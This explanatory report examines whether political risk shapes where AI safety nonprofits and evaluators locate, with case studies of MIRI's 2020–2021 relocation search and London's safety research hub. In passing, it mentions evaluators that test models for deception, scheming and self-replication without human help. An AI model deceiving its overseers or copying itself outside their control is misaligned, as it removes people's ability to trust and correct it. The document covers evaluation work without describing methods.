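# Where AI safety nonprofits and evaluators locate, and whether political risk decides it

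## The choices that make up a location, and the risks that bear on them

Independent AI safety organizations are nonprofits and small companies that study how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some do research or advise governments. Others, called evaluators, test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and are independent of the companies that built them. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) gives the examples of METR, an institute in Berkeley that tests whether models could replicate themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, a London group that looks for deception and scheming. The models come from frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable systems.

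Most AI safety nonprofits and evaluators are in a few places, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington. Since 2025, US nonprofits in many fields have been asking whether they need a base in another country. *US nonprofits seek refuge abroad* (Abrahams, 2025) reported that demand rose tenfold at one Canadian law firm and inquiries rose fivefold at a British one. Many of the nonprofits asking are worried about political risk, the chance that a government's decisions or hostility will damage an organization's legal status, money, staff or work.

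AI safety groups have their own reasons to worry about political risk. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes a White House memo attacking the movement and comments by David Sacks, a presidential adviser, who counts organizations tied to it as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". It is harder than it looks to establish whether such hostility decides where these groups settle, partly because a group's location is made up of several choices.

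### Four separate choices

An organization's legal home is the country or state under whose law it exists as a legal body. In the United States, founders also have to choose a legal form. Most charities seek 501(c)(3) status, which exempts them from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. A project without its own charity can work through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money and employs the staff on the project's behalf. Founders who expect to sell services may prefer a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose.

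Where the staff work is a separate choice, and so is where the money comes from. Evaluators must also choose where to get access to AI models. They often need versions that the public cannot yet use, and they sometimes need to do embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company for months with access close to an employee's. Only the developer, or a government that has an agreement with the developer, can grant this access.

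Fernhill, an invented evaluator, is registered in Delaware as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, and its fifteen researchers work in Toronto. A Swiss foundation provides most of its funding, and an AI company in London supplies early versions of its models. If the US tax authority revoked Fernhill's exemption, Fernhill would owe tax on its income and any US donors would lose their deduction, but its Canadian work permits, Swiss grant and access to the models would not be immediately affected. If Canada stopped renewing the permits, the Delaware registration would not help. A British rule against showing unreleased models to foreigners would halt the testing but would not affect Fernhill's charitable status, payroll or bank account. A headline saying that Fernhill was "moving to Britain" could refer to its registration, staff, funding or model access.

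Real organizations split in similar ways. Apollo Research combined a London staff with a US legal home. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a two-year, £640,000 grant from that US funder to a shared office for safety researchers in London. Foreign funding for US offices is rarer, because so much of the money is American. A 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Have your views on moving abroad changed*, noted that the movement's funding, talent and organizations cluster in the United States, and raised the question of whether groups in stable democracies should offer to host legal entities for the rest.

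### Kinds of political risk, and what each one hits

Losing tax-exempt status affects an organization's legal home and, as a result, its funding. The usual process is slow. According to Marquez (2026), in *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits*, the IRS, the US tax authority, may first check a charity's filed forms for compliance. If something looks wrong, it can begin an audit, examining the books and questioning officers and staff. Grounds for an audit include electioneering, too much lobbying, benefit to private parties and activities outside the charitable purpose. After the audit, the IRS can revoke the exemption or reclassify a public charity as a private foundation. Marquez notes that audits of nonprofits are relatively rare. To limit political use of audits, section 7217 of the tax code forbids senior executive officials to ask the IRS, even indirectly, to audit a particular taxpayer.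 Senators cited it in a letter to the Treasury, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), because they feared that officials were ignoring it.

In theory, a nonprofit could lose its tax exemption faster. *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations*, an article in the opinion newsletter The UnPopulist that quotes the Wall Street Journal at length, explains that a group designated as a supporter of terrorism loses its exemption automatically, without an audit, and cannot contest the loss on tax grounds. This is unlikely to happen to an organization that tests chatbots, but it would come with much less warning than an audit, which matters to anyone deciding how early to prepare.

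An organization's exposure depends on its legal form. A public benefit corporation has no tax exemption to lose. A project under a fiscal sponsor relies on the sponsor's exemption, so trouble over an unrelated project under the same sponsor can affect it.

Limits on grants abroad affect only funding, and only when the funder and recipient are in different countries. Abrahams mentions reports that the White House had considered banning overseas grantmaking. Such a ban would barely affect a Berkeley group with Californian donors but could close a London group that depends on American grants. Caution among funders can have a similar effect without a ban. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a large British grantmaker, halted its funding to US organizations because it found the regulatory position unclear.

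Visa limits affect staffing, and their effect depends partly on the organization's legal form. Certain nonprofit research employers can sponsor US H-1B visas for skilled workers outside the annual quota. A founder who chooses a PBC to escape the politics of charity status would ordinarily lose that option and be subject to the quota like other companies.

An investigation first affects a nonprofit's legal home, but the burden spreads to the other parts of its location. State officials can bring investigations, as can the tax authority and other federal agencies. Kelner (2025), in *Practical Advice for Nonprofits and Donors After the Presidential Memorandum*, points out that state attorneys general have pursued nonprofits over charitable registration. Mintz (2026), who is general counsel of the MacArthur Foundation, a large US grantmaker, but writes in a personal capacity, warns in *Inside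 Job* that even a group with a strong case may have to hand over thousands of documents and let lawyers question its executives under oath.

This kind of risk has already reached an evaluator. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, had included METR in an inquiry into the dangers of AI. An agency looking into AI companies could want an evaluator's records for ordinary reasons, so the inquiry doesn't prove hostility, but METR would have to answer the demands either way.

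Losing a friendly government partner can reduce evaluators' access to models. CEPA reports that when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing organization, was the only non-American body with access to assess it. The institute also has access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributes this to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. A later government could withdraw the first three, which would hurt independent evaluators that had built their work around the institute.

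A government can also block a company from giving testers access to its models. The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* mentions that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos and a second model, Fable 5. Such a rule applies by nationality, so on its face it would cover a British researcher in Berkeley as well as one in London, and changing their organization's legal home would not help either of them.

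Most of the evidence that these risks have grown comes from outside AI. Mintz's list of fields under pressure in 2025 covers racial justice, climate, voting rights, immigration and reproductive rights, but not AI safety. In May 2026 he wrote that the IRS had not yet visibly acted on the president's demands. The argument that the risks have grown for AI safety groups rests on analogy with those other fields, the hostility towards effective altruism and the FTC's interest in METR.

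### What else could explain a location

Talent is the plainest alternative to political risk as an explanation. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, the founders of a shared office for safety researchers wrote that they chose London partly because its researchers and software engineers were concentrated and underused. They also wanted to be close to AI companies, and by their account London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI labs had offices.

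Funders also influence where an organization locates. A young nonprofit often gets most of its budget from a few donors, and it helps to be near enough to meet them. Access to governments explains offices in Washington and Brussels that would make little sense for a pure research group. The need for access can be mistaken for political risk because both concern politics, but it draws an organization towards the government that might harm it.

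Several of these reasons can apply at once. When the UK's AI Security Institute planned a San Francisco office, it cited the Bay Area's tech talent, the large AI labs and relations with the United States, in a statement quoted in CoStar's *British Government's AI Safety Branch Plans First US Hub in San Francisco*. The institute is a government body and had no need to move away from a tax authority, but it still wanted staff near the companies.

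Founders' personal lives are the least documented explanation for where an organization locates. People start organizations where they studied, where a partner has a job or where they can legally live, and they seldom mention this in an announcement. For a group of five or ten people, these circumstances may decide the location before anyone compares the alternatives.

Talent, funders and companies are all concentrated in the Bay Area, so a move there could be explained equally well by any of the three. Ruby (2020) dates the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's arrival to 2005, that of the charity evaluator GiveWell to 2013 and that of the careers organization 80,000 Hours to 2016. Any claim that politics now decides location has to account for these moves, which began many years before the current political disputes.

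### Five tests

The most direct evidence of why an organization chose a location is the reason it gave at the time, because people revise their account of their motives once they know how events turned out. Even these reasons are often mixed. Rao (2025), in *Fearing Trump action, US nonprofits seek shelter in the UK*, reported that the Committee to Protect Journalists, a US press freedom charity, attributed its planned British entity partly to a long-standing wish to raise money abroad and partly to the actions of the new administration. Lawyers who sell help with setting up abroad also gave differing explanations. In Abrahams's reporting, a Toronto lawyer attributed the interest in Canada to American politics, while London lawyers cited wider fundraising and a convenient time zone.

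It is easier to check whether the timing of a decision matches political events. The relevant date is when the organization made the decision, since registration can come months later. The Committee to Protect Journalists made its decision at a special board meeting in April 2025, when nonprofits were waiting to see which executive orders would come. A close match suggests that politics influenced the decision, but it is weaker evidence when political events happen every week, because almost any date will then fall near one.

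The direction of a move is also evidence. We would expect an organization that fears the US government to move something out of its reach, while one that opens its first American office during the quarrel evidently cares more about something else. The four choices have to be judged separately, because a group might hire in San Francisco and put its reserves into a British charity in the same year, and we could infer nothing about the reserves from the hiring.

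The form of a move can be the most revealing evidence of its purpose, because registers and job advertisements record it regardless of what the organization announces. A second entity, meaning a separate legal body set up in another country, suggests insurance against political risk if it has a board and a bank account but no staff. *Protecting U.S. Grantmaking During Political Instability*, published by The Social Change Nest, describes the benefit as "jurisdictional distance", since assets in a UK entity come under UK charity law. The Social Change Nest is a UK organization with a stake in the question, but the legal point holds. An office full of researchers two streets from an AI company suggests that the organization wants access to that company.

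It is hardest to tell whether an organization would have moved anyway. Plans that predate the political threat help answer this, as do comparisons with similar organizations that moved without facing one. Abrahams found groups that had considered opening a foreign branch for some time before politics may have prompted them to act. In such cases, politics may explain only the timing of the move.

These tests matter because an organization's silence about politics is weak evidence that politics played no part in its choice. An organization with a political motive has good reason to hide it. Mintz lists public statements about the administration among the things that make a foundation a target. One experienced nonprofit leader would discuss foreign entities with Abrahams only anonymously, and the Clooney Foundation for Justice did not answer when she asked why it had recently joined the British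 charity register. *Beyond protection against political volatility*, a pitch to US philanthropies by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an international structure as "not a political statement" but prudent diversification.

Publicity can harm an organization even when its dispute is with a private company. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, after news coverage of a subpoena from OpenAI. Evaluators also have reason to avoid attention because they need companies and governments of all political leanings to trust their results.

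A group's silence about politics is only weak evidence that politics did not drive its move, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that politics did or did not drive a move, and that groups without a political motive never claim one. If 80% of politically motivated groups keep quiet, silence lowers the observer's estimate that politics drove the move from 50% to about 44%. If only 20% keep quiet, it lowers the estimate to about 17%. The behaviour of the lawyers' clients suggests the true share is nearer 80%. Silence still lowers the estimate, so it is not evidence of a hidden political motive.

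## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan to leave the Bay Area, 2020–2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit founded in 2000, spent about nine months in 2020 and 2021 publicly considering whether to leave Berkeley. Its staff published their criteria, named the towns they were looking at and answered objections from strangers. The criteria included political conditions in the United States from the start, so we can compare MIRI's stated political concerns with its decision.

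### How the institute came to California

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, it moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area on 2 February 2005. The compilers write that it moved to be closer to Silicon Valley's technology companies and research institutions, but they cite a source only for the date, so the explanation may be their own.

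The institute moved to California more than ten months before it received major support from Peter Thiel, a technology investor and its key donor in those years. That support began with an offer to match gifts of up to $100,000, which opened on 20 December 2005. This order of events counts against the simplest version of a suggestion made by some people in the effective altruism movement, that the institute moved to be near its funders. Thiel's money later became a large part of its income. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute's staff put its income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000, or between 36% and 50%, came from Thiel. The institute may have gone to California hoping to meet donors like him, but the record is better evidence that funders gave it a reason to stay.

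By 2020 Open Philanthropy had replaced Thiel as MIRI's main funder. MIRI reported in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, about two-thirds of its funding to that point. It felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. The location criteria its staff published in 2020 and 2021 do not mention closeness to funders.

### Canada or New Hampshire

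The pandemic made the Berkeley office unavailable in March 2020, and MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas. Many of its researchers spent the year living and working in small quarantine groups. That autumn, a MIRI employee wrote in an online discussion that the institute was "very seriously considering" moving to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States. The options included the Toronto area, New Hampshire and other parts of the Northeast. The employee stressed that MIRI had no concrete plan and might well stay.

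The employee also gave an unranked list of factors that people at MIRI were discussing. These included the drawbacks of leaving friends and colleagues, the quality of government, the cost of living, air quality, reliable electricity, daylight, and how easily the institute could hire people and bring in visitors. The list also included local culture, because people tend to copy the habits of those around them, and the risk that conditions might suddenly get much worse, for example through nuclear attacks or violence becoming more acceptable.

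In December 2020 MIRI wrote that its staff had been weighing a move out of the Bay Area for several years. It cited the housing crisis and "other governance failures", the local culture and the risk of a turn for the worse. The political complaint it spelled out was about housing, which is largely a Californian problem. Moving had also become easier because many staff had already left Berkeley. MIRI called its researchers' comfort in the new place "a particularly large factor", since it expected comfort to improve their research. Some researchers had found surprisingly large benefits in living in a quiet area with colleagues, where they tested ideas and changed direction faster.

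### One hub or several

MIRI's deliberations overlapped with a debate about whether the wider rationalist community should move. This network of people interested in reasoning and the risks of AI grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong, and many of its members worked for MIRI and neighbouring organizations. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a November 2020 post by a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, estimated that at least 400 members lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic and recommended that both the community and MIRI stay there.

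Much of the author's case rested on job mobility. The author and Habryka, who had helped to relaunch LessWrong, had each worked at four different rationalist or effective altruist organizations, which was possible because so many of them were in one place. It is also easier to quit a job in Berkeley, where a programmer can find other work without losing her friends, than in a small town with one suitable employer, where she would have to give up both her job and her friends. The author feared that this would make people reluctant to join MIRI in such a town and afraid to quit once they had joined.

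Recruitment was another reason to stay, because technology jobs and the university steadily bring talented young people to Berkeley. When the author and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. The author also worried that visa requirements would stop people from following it to Canada.

The argument about chance meetings is harder to assess. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have relaunched LessWrong if he had not known a collaborator socially in the Bay Area. The collaborator replied that he had laid the groundwork while living in Austin and had kept in touch by flying to reunions. But he also recalled that Habryka decided on the project at a New Year's party, shortly after the collaborator moved to the Bay Area. So the work began while the two lived in different places, though living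 near each other may have helped it start in earnest.

The collaborator argued more generally that concentration helps people get work done but dispersal helps with recruitment, because a healthy group near every major university reaches people whom a single hub never would. Even *Location Discussion Takeaways* suggested that groups in other cities might have been stronger if they had not kept losing members to Berkeley. It favored community support for smaller hubs such as Prague, which is easier for EU citizens to move to than the United States.

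Others argued that dispersal would make the community more resilient. If everyone lives in one place, a harmful idea, a bad social norm or a coordinated attack from outside can damage the whole community at once. A single hub also absorbs the biases of the society around it. One participant pointed out that a second hub would need only enough people to sustain it, not a majority of the community to agree on a city. The main counterargument was money. Another participant estimated that software engineers who moved from the Bay Area to Berlin would earn about 70% less.

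Much of this disagreement is about whether people need to live near each other to benefit from a hub, or whether regular visits would provide most of the benefits. Another question is how much warning a hub would have if local conditions deteriorated. *Location Discussion Takeaways* expects that people would see trouble coming and could get out in time with a car and a passport. A reader replied that anyone convinced that the country would collapse within a decade should leave immediately, because nobody can time a collapse, but the reader wasn't convinced that it would happen. Both arguments concern people's physical safety. A researcher can drive to Canada in a day, but she can't take a charity's tax exemption or bank account with her, so the argument that there will be time to leave is much weaker for an organization than for a person.

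### The search of 2021

On 8 May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who led MIRI's communications, announced that the institute was moving "with high probability" and would probably choose a place within six weeks. By then Canada was no longer among the leading options. His post, *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* (Bensinger, 2021), described a search that had taken hundreds of hours and produced about 30 promising areas, all in the United States.

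The institute wanted a campus, or a site that could become one, with at least 20 acres and ideally more than 50. The site had to be quiet and close to nature, but near enough to a city for restaurants, taxis and a social life. Bensinger grouped the criteria under three rough, overlapping headings. The biggest was whether researchers could think well there, which covered peaceful walks, the attitudes of people nearby and usable buildings. The second was whether staff would enjoy living there, which included housing costs, safety, taxes and weather. The last was social quality, meaning whether staff could make friends, partners could find jobs, and colleagues and potential recruits could visit easily.

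Only two areas had a property that met most of these requirements. Bellingham, in Washington State, is a town of about 90,000 people between Seattle and Vancouver, with forest trails and homes at roughly 40% of Berkeley's price per square foot. Peekskill, in New York State, has about 24,000 people and is a little over an hour by train from New York City, which the institute preferred to be near rather than Seattle. Bensinger's other favourites were the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, the Austin area in Texas, and Reno in Nevada, but the search had not found a suitable campus in any of them. He thought there was about a 50% chance that the institute would move to Peekskill, Bellingham or somewhere similar, and a 50% chance that it would give up on a campus and move to offices in a city such as Reno.

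*MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* drew 163 comments. The one with the most votes came from someone who had ties to the funder Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally. This commenter thought both leading towns were too far from major cities, which would seriously hamper hiring, arguably the thing MIRI most needed to do well. Another reader added that people with working partners would be the most likely to turn down a job there, because two careers are easier to combine in a large city. People who had lived in upstate New York warned that an hour on the train to Grand Central meant closer to two hours to an actual destination. One person who expected to move with the group estimated a 40% chance of giving up within a year or two if the group settled near Seattle, because of the dark winters.

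Some commenters cited politics as a reason to avoid particular places. One asked whether MIRI had considered the abortion restrictions Texas was passing, which would be close to a deal-breaker for his fiancée, and another reader felt the same way. Several suggested places outside the United States, including Oxford, London, Scotland, Australia and Singapore. Others objected that immigration rules made Britain much less practical and that Singapore was too socially conservative.

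### How much politics weighed

Political conditions were among MIRI's reasons for considering a move. Bensinger wanted a city where riots and political violence were unlikely, taxes probably wouldn't rise sharply, and no level of government was likely to turn "very anti-technologist" within ten years. He also asked whether people could feel safe and think without distraction there if the country became more chaotic. He was still open to Canada or another country if a backlash against technology or a revolt against the rich seemed unlikely there.

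These worries differ from the ones that have led US nonprofits to consult lawyers since 2025. MIRI's published criteria did not mention the loss of charity status, an investigation or a ban on foreign grants. The closest worry was a government hostile to technology, but Bensinger did not tie it to the institute's legal position. MIRI had been tax-exempt since 2001, so higher income taxes would have fallen on its staff.

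The institute never published weights for its criteria, so it is unclear exactly how much politics counted. It seems to have counted for little in the choice between countries, since all five favourites were in the United States. Moving from California to New York or Washington State would have changed the state government, the attorney general and local conditions, but the institute would still have been subject to the same federal tax authority and courts.

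In the autumn of 2020, around the time of the US presidential election, MIRI's two main options were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire. By the following May, with a new president in office, no foreign city was among the favourites. The change of president may have influenced this, but the visa problem and the difficulty of finding a campus could also explain it, and nobody from MIRI gave the election as a reason. *Location Discussion Takeaways* suggests that a "nebulous fear of the US political situation" lay behind many people's wish to move. It describes this fear as puzzling, because widespread violence seemed very unlikely and rural areas were not obviously safer. These comments are about the wider community, so they are only indirect evidence of what MIRI's leaders thought.

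### The decision to stay

In late June 2021 Blake Borgeson, the MIRI board member who had led the search, announced that the institute would not leave the Bay Area. His main reason was uncertainty about MIRI's strategy. Six months earlier, the institute had concluded that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and it was still looking for a replacement. Borgeson did not want to pay a large upfront cost based on a guess about what the institute would look like in two or five years.

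A move can be worth making on average and still be worth postponing. In an invented example, a move costs $1.5 million and then brings benefits worth $300,000 a year for as long as the institute's plans suit the new site, which is equally likely to be ten years or two. Moving at once gains $1.5 million in the long case and loses $900,000 in the short one, an average gain of $300,000. If the institute could find out within a year which case it was in, it could wait and move only in the long case. It would give up one year of benefits but avoid the loss, and its average gain would be $600,000. This reasoning matches Borgeson's, and it is stronger for an organization that has just abandoned its main project.

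Borgeson's other reasons were local. Bellingham seemed increasingly isolated, and its dark winters had become a greater concern. The area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country. He did not cite politics as a reason to stay or say that it had improved. MIRI also found a way to get some of the benefits of moving without committing the whole institute to a new town. Over the next twelve months, it planned to put less emphasis on working from Berkeley, which gave staff some choice about where to live, and it expected some of them to live elsewhere.

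The decision would stand "unless a new impetus comes along to move some time in the future". Borgeson did not say what would count as an impetus, but judging by the criteria from May, a suitable property, a settled strategy or a sharp worsening of political conditions could each have qualified. MIRI could still move later, but nobody would keep searching in the meantime.

The yearly highlights in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which run to 2024, include no later move. MIRI has made policy and communications its main focus, and in 2024 it started an AI governance research team. A secluded campus would suit that work less well than the technical research MIRI was doing in 2020, since people who advise governments need to meet officials. MIRI does not appear to have made any public statement about moving since 2025, when the political pressure on US nonprofits grew, and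 it is unclear how many of its staff now work in Berkeley.

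## London as a base for safety research

When readers of MIRI's 2021 discussion proposed London, others replied that British immigration rules made it impractical. About two years later, researchers opened a shared AI safety office in London and listed easier immigration among the city's advantages. London is now the field's second centre after the San Francisco Bay Area. It has the headquarters of a frontier AI company, strong universities nearby, several training programmes and a government institute that tests AI models. Nearly all of this was in place before Donald Trump won the November 2024 US presidential election.

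### Google DeepMind and the universities

DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010, and Google later bought it. Many start-ups and research organizations grew up around it, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency summarizing a Nature article. The agency also credits University College London, Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, for this growth. Built In's *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*, citing The Times, puts Google DeepMind's UK workforce at 2,000.

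Independent groups get staff and mentors from DeepMind. CEPA reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hired leading researchers away from the company. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher who mentors newcomers to the field, wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that two of his trainees had worked from the shared office. But DeepMind competes for the same people and can usually pay them more.

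### The shared office

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs the shared office, which opened in September 2023, about fourteen months before the US election. Two of its co-founders, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, also founded and still lead MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, mostly in Berkeley. They kept MATS running in California while they helped to start the London office, which makes it unlikely that they wanted to leave the United States.

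In the founders' announcement, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote that much of London's talent was going unused because many researchers and engineers who wanted to work on AI safety could not or would not move to the Bay Area, because of visas, partners, family or culture. The founders also liked having officials and researchers within half an hour of each other, and expected London to suit visitors from the United States and Europe. Their only complaint about American policy was its less favourable immigration rules.

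They also cited the government's first AI safety summit and the institute that came out of it, but neither can have prompted the opening, because the summit took place two months later. The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, already existed, so the founders may have anticipated the government's direction.

LISA's office houses small organizations, training programmes and individual researchers. Its early members included Apollo Research, the AI start-up Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. By early 2025, when LISA advertised for a chief executive, it had five full-time staff and hosted six programmes, as well as researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organizations and universities. LASR Labs, a training programme that will use the office from January 2027, lists Apollo, the think tank IAPS and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover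 AI, among the groups there.

The Charity Commission's register entry, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, shows that the company behind LISA's office became a charity on 14 January 2025, six days before Trump took office. Preparations seem to have begun more than three months before his election. The company, which had existed since June 2023, adopted new articles of association on 25 July 2024. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd* records that three directors resigned that day, including the office's research director and operations director. The resignations fit a move to charitable status because English charities do not normally pay their trustees. The change also moved nothing abroad, since LISA was already a British company.

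Much of LISA's funding is American. Open Philanthropy gave it £640,000 for the office, then £563,600 in July 2024 and £1,268,000 in March 2025, two months into the new US administration. A separately listed grant of $237,000 brings Open Philanthropy's total to about $3.4 million.

LISA would struggle without such grants. Early on, it told potential donors that a basic service with room for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year. Endole puts its net assets at the end of June 2024 at about £303,000, enough for at most four months at that rate. A US ban on foreign grants would force LISA to find another donor quickly.

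### What sharing saves a new group

At full capacity, LISA's basic budget came to about $10,000 a year for each researcher. If half the desks were empty, the same budget would come to about $20,000 each. A group outside the office would have to rent rooms and pay somebody to run them. LISA does not pass on the full amount to everyone, and its rates for long-term residents vary with their circumstances.

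The tenants put more weight on time and contacts than on rent. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that the office saved his staff from organizing food and equipment and had led to several research collaborations. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs met her first full-time research hire there, and BlueDot Impact found extra teachers at the last minute for workshops with the UK government.

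LISA collected these accounts to show donors, so they are likely to be favourable. Leap Labs might have found a good researcher some other way. Still, the hire is better evidence than general praise, because it is a specific event that depended on two people using the same office. It also suggests why groups stay in London. A group that left would lose touch with the people it meets at lunch, some of whom it might want to hire.

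LISA also planned to save new groups legal work. Founders often have to set up a legal entity before they can accept grants, which takes time from research. Fox and colleagues listed fiscal sponsorship and formal employment of a group's staff as "upcoming" services that would remove this step. A group that used both could start work without incorporating anywhere. In practice, it would then have a British legal base without having compared it with an American one.

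### Training programmes and American visas

Much of London's value as a place to hire comes from its training programmes. Fox describes ARENA as a four- to five-week bootcamp in machine-learning engineering for AI safety. LASR Labs runs for thirteen weeks and pays participants £15,000 towards living costs. Pivotal's nine-week fellowship in early 2026 offered mentors from organizations including Google DeepMind and AISI, according to Harvard career services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow*.

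Some MATS graduates go on to start organizations. MATS quotes one of them, Hobbhahn, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. Bringing people to a city for three months can therefore affect where organizations settle years later.

MATS also uses London for people who cannot get a US visa. In its listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, MATS offered them London as an alternative to Berkeley, where most fellows would work. MATS says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it would probably be able to support such people from its London office.

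London seems to have become more prominent in the programme since then. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a cohort working in both Berkeley and London, and MATS plans to run its winter 2027 cohort mainly in the same two cities. US visas becoming harder to get or a growing number of British mentors could explain this, but MATS gives no reason in these descriptions.

London already protects MATS against one political risk, the refusal of US visas, because fellows who cannot enter the United States can work there instead. But the arrangement predates the second Trump administration. MATS trainees were working in London in 2023, and LISA's founders said then that easier immigration was one reason the programme ran there. A London base would not help MATS if it lost its American charitable status.

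### The AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, a year before the US election. It came out of the summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park. AISI tests advanced models before their developers release them, studies the risks and advises ministers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google.

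The institute has grown quickly from just over 30 London staff in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. By September 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models, according to British government figures in *Король Чарльз собрал лидеров ИИ в Британии* (2026), published on the Ukrainian financial news site Минфин. The total number of employees is larger, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which has hired an AISI strategist as its chief executive, describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff".

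Mint's *AI oversight* puts the UK agency's funding at £240 million from the government in 2025 and about £66 million a year. The equivalent US agency gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK's annual figure. That difference gives people who want to test models for a government a reason to work in London, whatever they think of American politics.

AISI also supports the independent groups around it. LISA's founders described Apollo as one of AISI's partners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models. Evaluators can use Inspect from anywhere, so it alone gives them no reason to move to London. Direct contact with AISI's researchers is harder to get from outside the city.

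Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to go further and help British testing firms win public contracts. They argue that some uses of AI, especially in critical infrastructure, will need domestic firms to do the testing, and that AISI should help set the standard. If ministers agreed, being registered in Britain would bring an evaluator business. A foreign evaluator might then register there for commercial reasons, though from outside the move would look much like an attempt to get away from Washington.

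### The pull of San Francisco

While London was growing as a base for safety research, AISI, the UK government's own institute there, announced on 20 May 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco. Joe Biden was still president, and the institute was only six months old. *Announcing our San Francisco office* lists among the attractions the Bay Area's talent and AI companies, working closely with AISI's American counterpart, and engaging with the wider research community. Computer Weekly reported that AISI planned to start by hiring a research director and a technical team.

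AISI already had Google DeepMind nearby but still thought a Bay Area office was worth the cost. Of its stated reasons, only cooperation with the American institute depended much on who was president.

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at AISI in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. In May 2026 he announced that he would move back to the Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Reflections on AISI*, he attributed the move to "family reasons". He called AISI his favourite job to date, encouraged others to apply for his post and planned to continue as an adviser.

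Irving was leaving London for family reasons, not to get better access to AI companies' models. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside an AI company, where researchers have deeper access. By 2026 he thought this was true of only some of it, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the most advanced models, and that independent groups could do much more than he had assumed. This change of view should have made it easier for him to stay in London.

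He was also moving towards the political risk that was worrying many American charities. He may have judged the risk to be small, or less important than his family. He did not mention politics or say where he would register the organization. He could still choose a legal home outside the United States, so his move is good evidence about where he wanted to live but weaker evidence about legal risk.

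### The AI companies and Britain's claim to stability

American AI companies have expanded in London. OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States there in mid-2023. On 26 February 2026 it announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco (MLex, *OpenAI London research hub reaffirms UK as leader for safe AI*, 2026). It had about 30 researchers in the city then, according to Built In, and did not say how many it would add. According to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*, the company said it chose London for Britain's concentration of talent and its universities. It may also have wanted to be near the staff of DeepMind, a rival it had already hired from.

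Mediafax reports that Anthropic has also expanded in London, but gives no headcount. A larger company presence gives the nonprofits more potential recruits and more people to meet, but also more competition over salaries. It does not guarantee access to unreleased models, because a company's headquarters may decide who gets to test them.

The British government has used this growth to promote the country to companies that might invest in AI. According to Mediafax's account of the Nature article, published in July 2026, the government presents Britain as more stable than the United States and more flexible in its regulation than the European Union. Experts quoted in the article explained the companies' interest somewhat differently, citing the quality of academic research, the legal environment and cooperation with the authorities. The claim that Britain is more stable comes from a government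 trying to attract investment, and neither OpenAI nor the experts gave fear of American instability as a reason.

LISA and MATS have not given Britain's stability as a reason for working in London. They began there in 2023, so they are unlikely to have been responding to the Trump administration. Stability could still matter to a nonprofit choosing a location now, and it gives a charity some reason to register in Britain, since the IRS cannot revoke a British charity's status.

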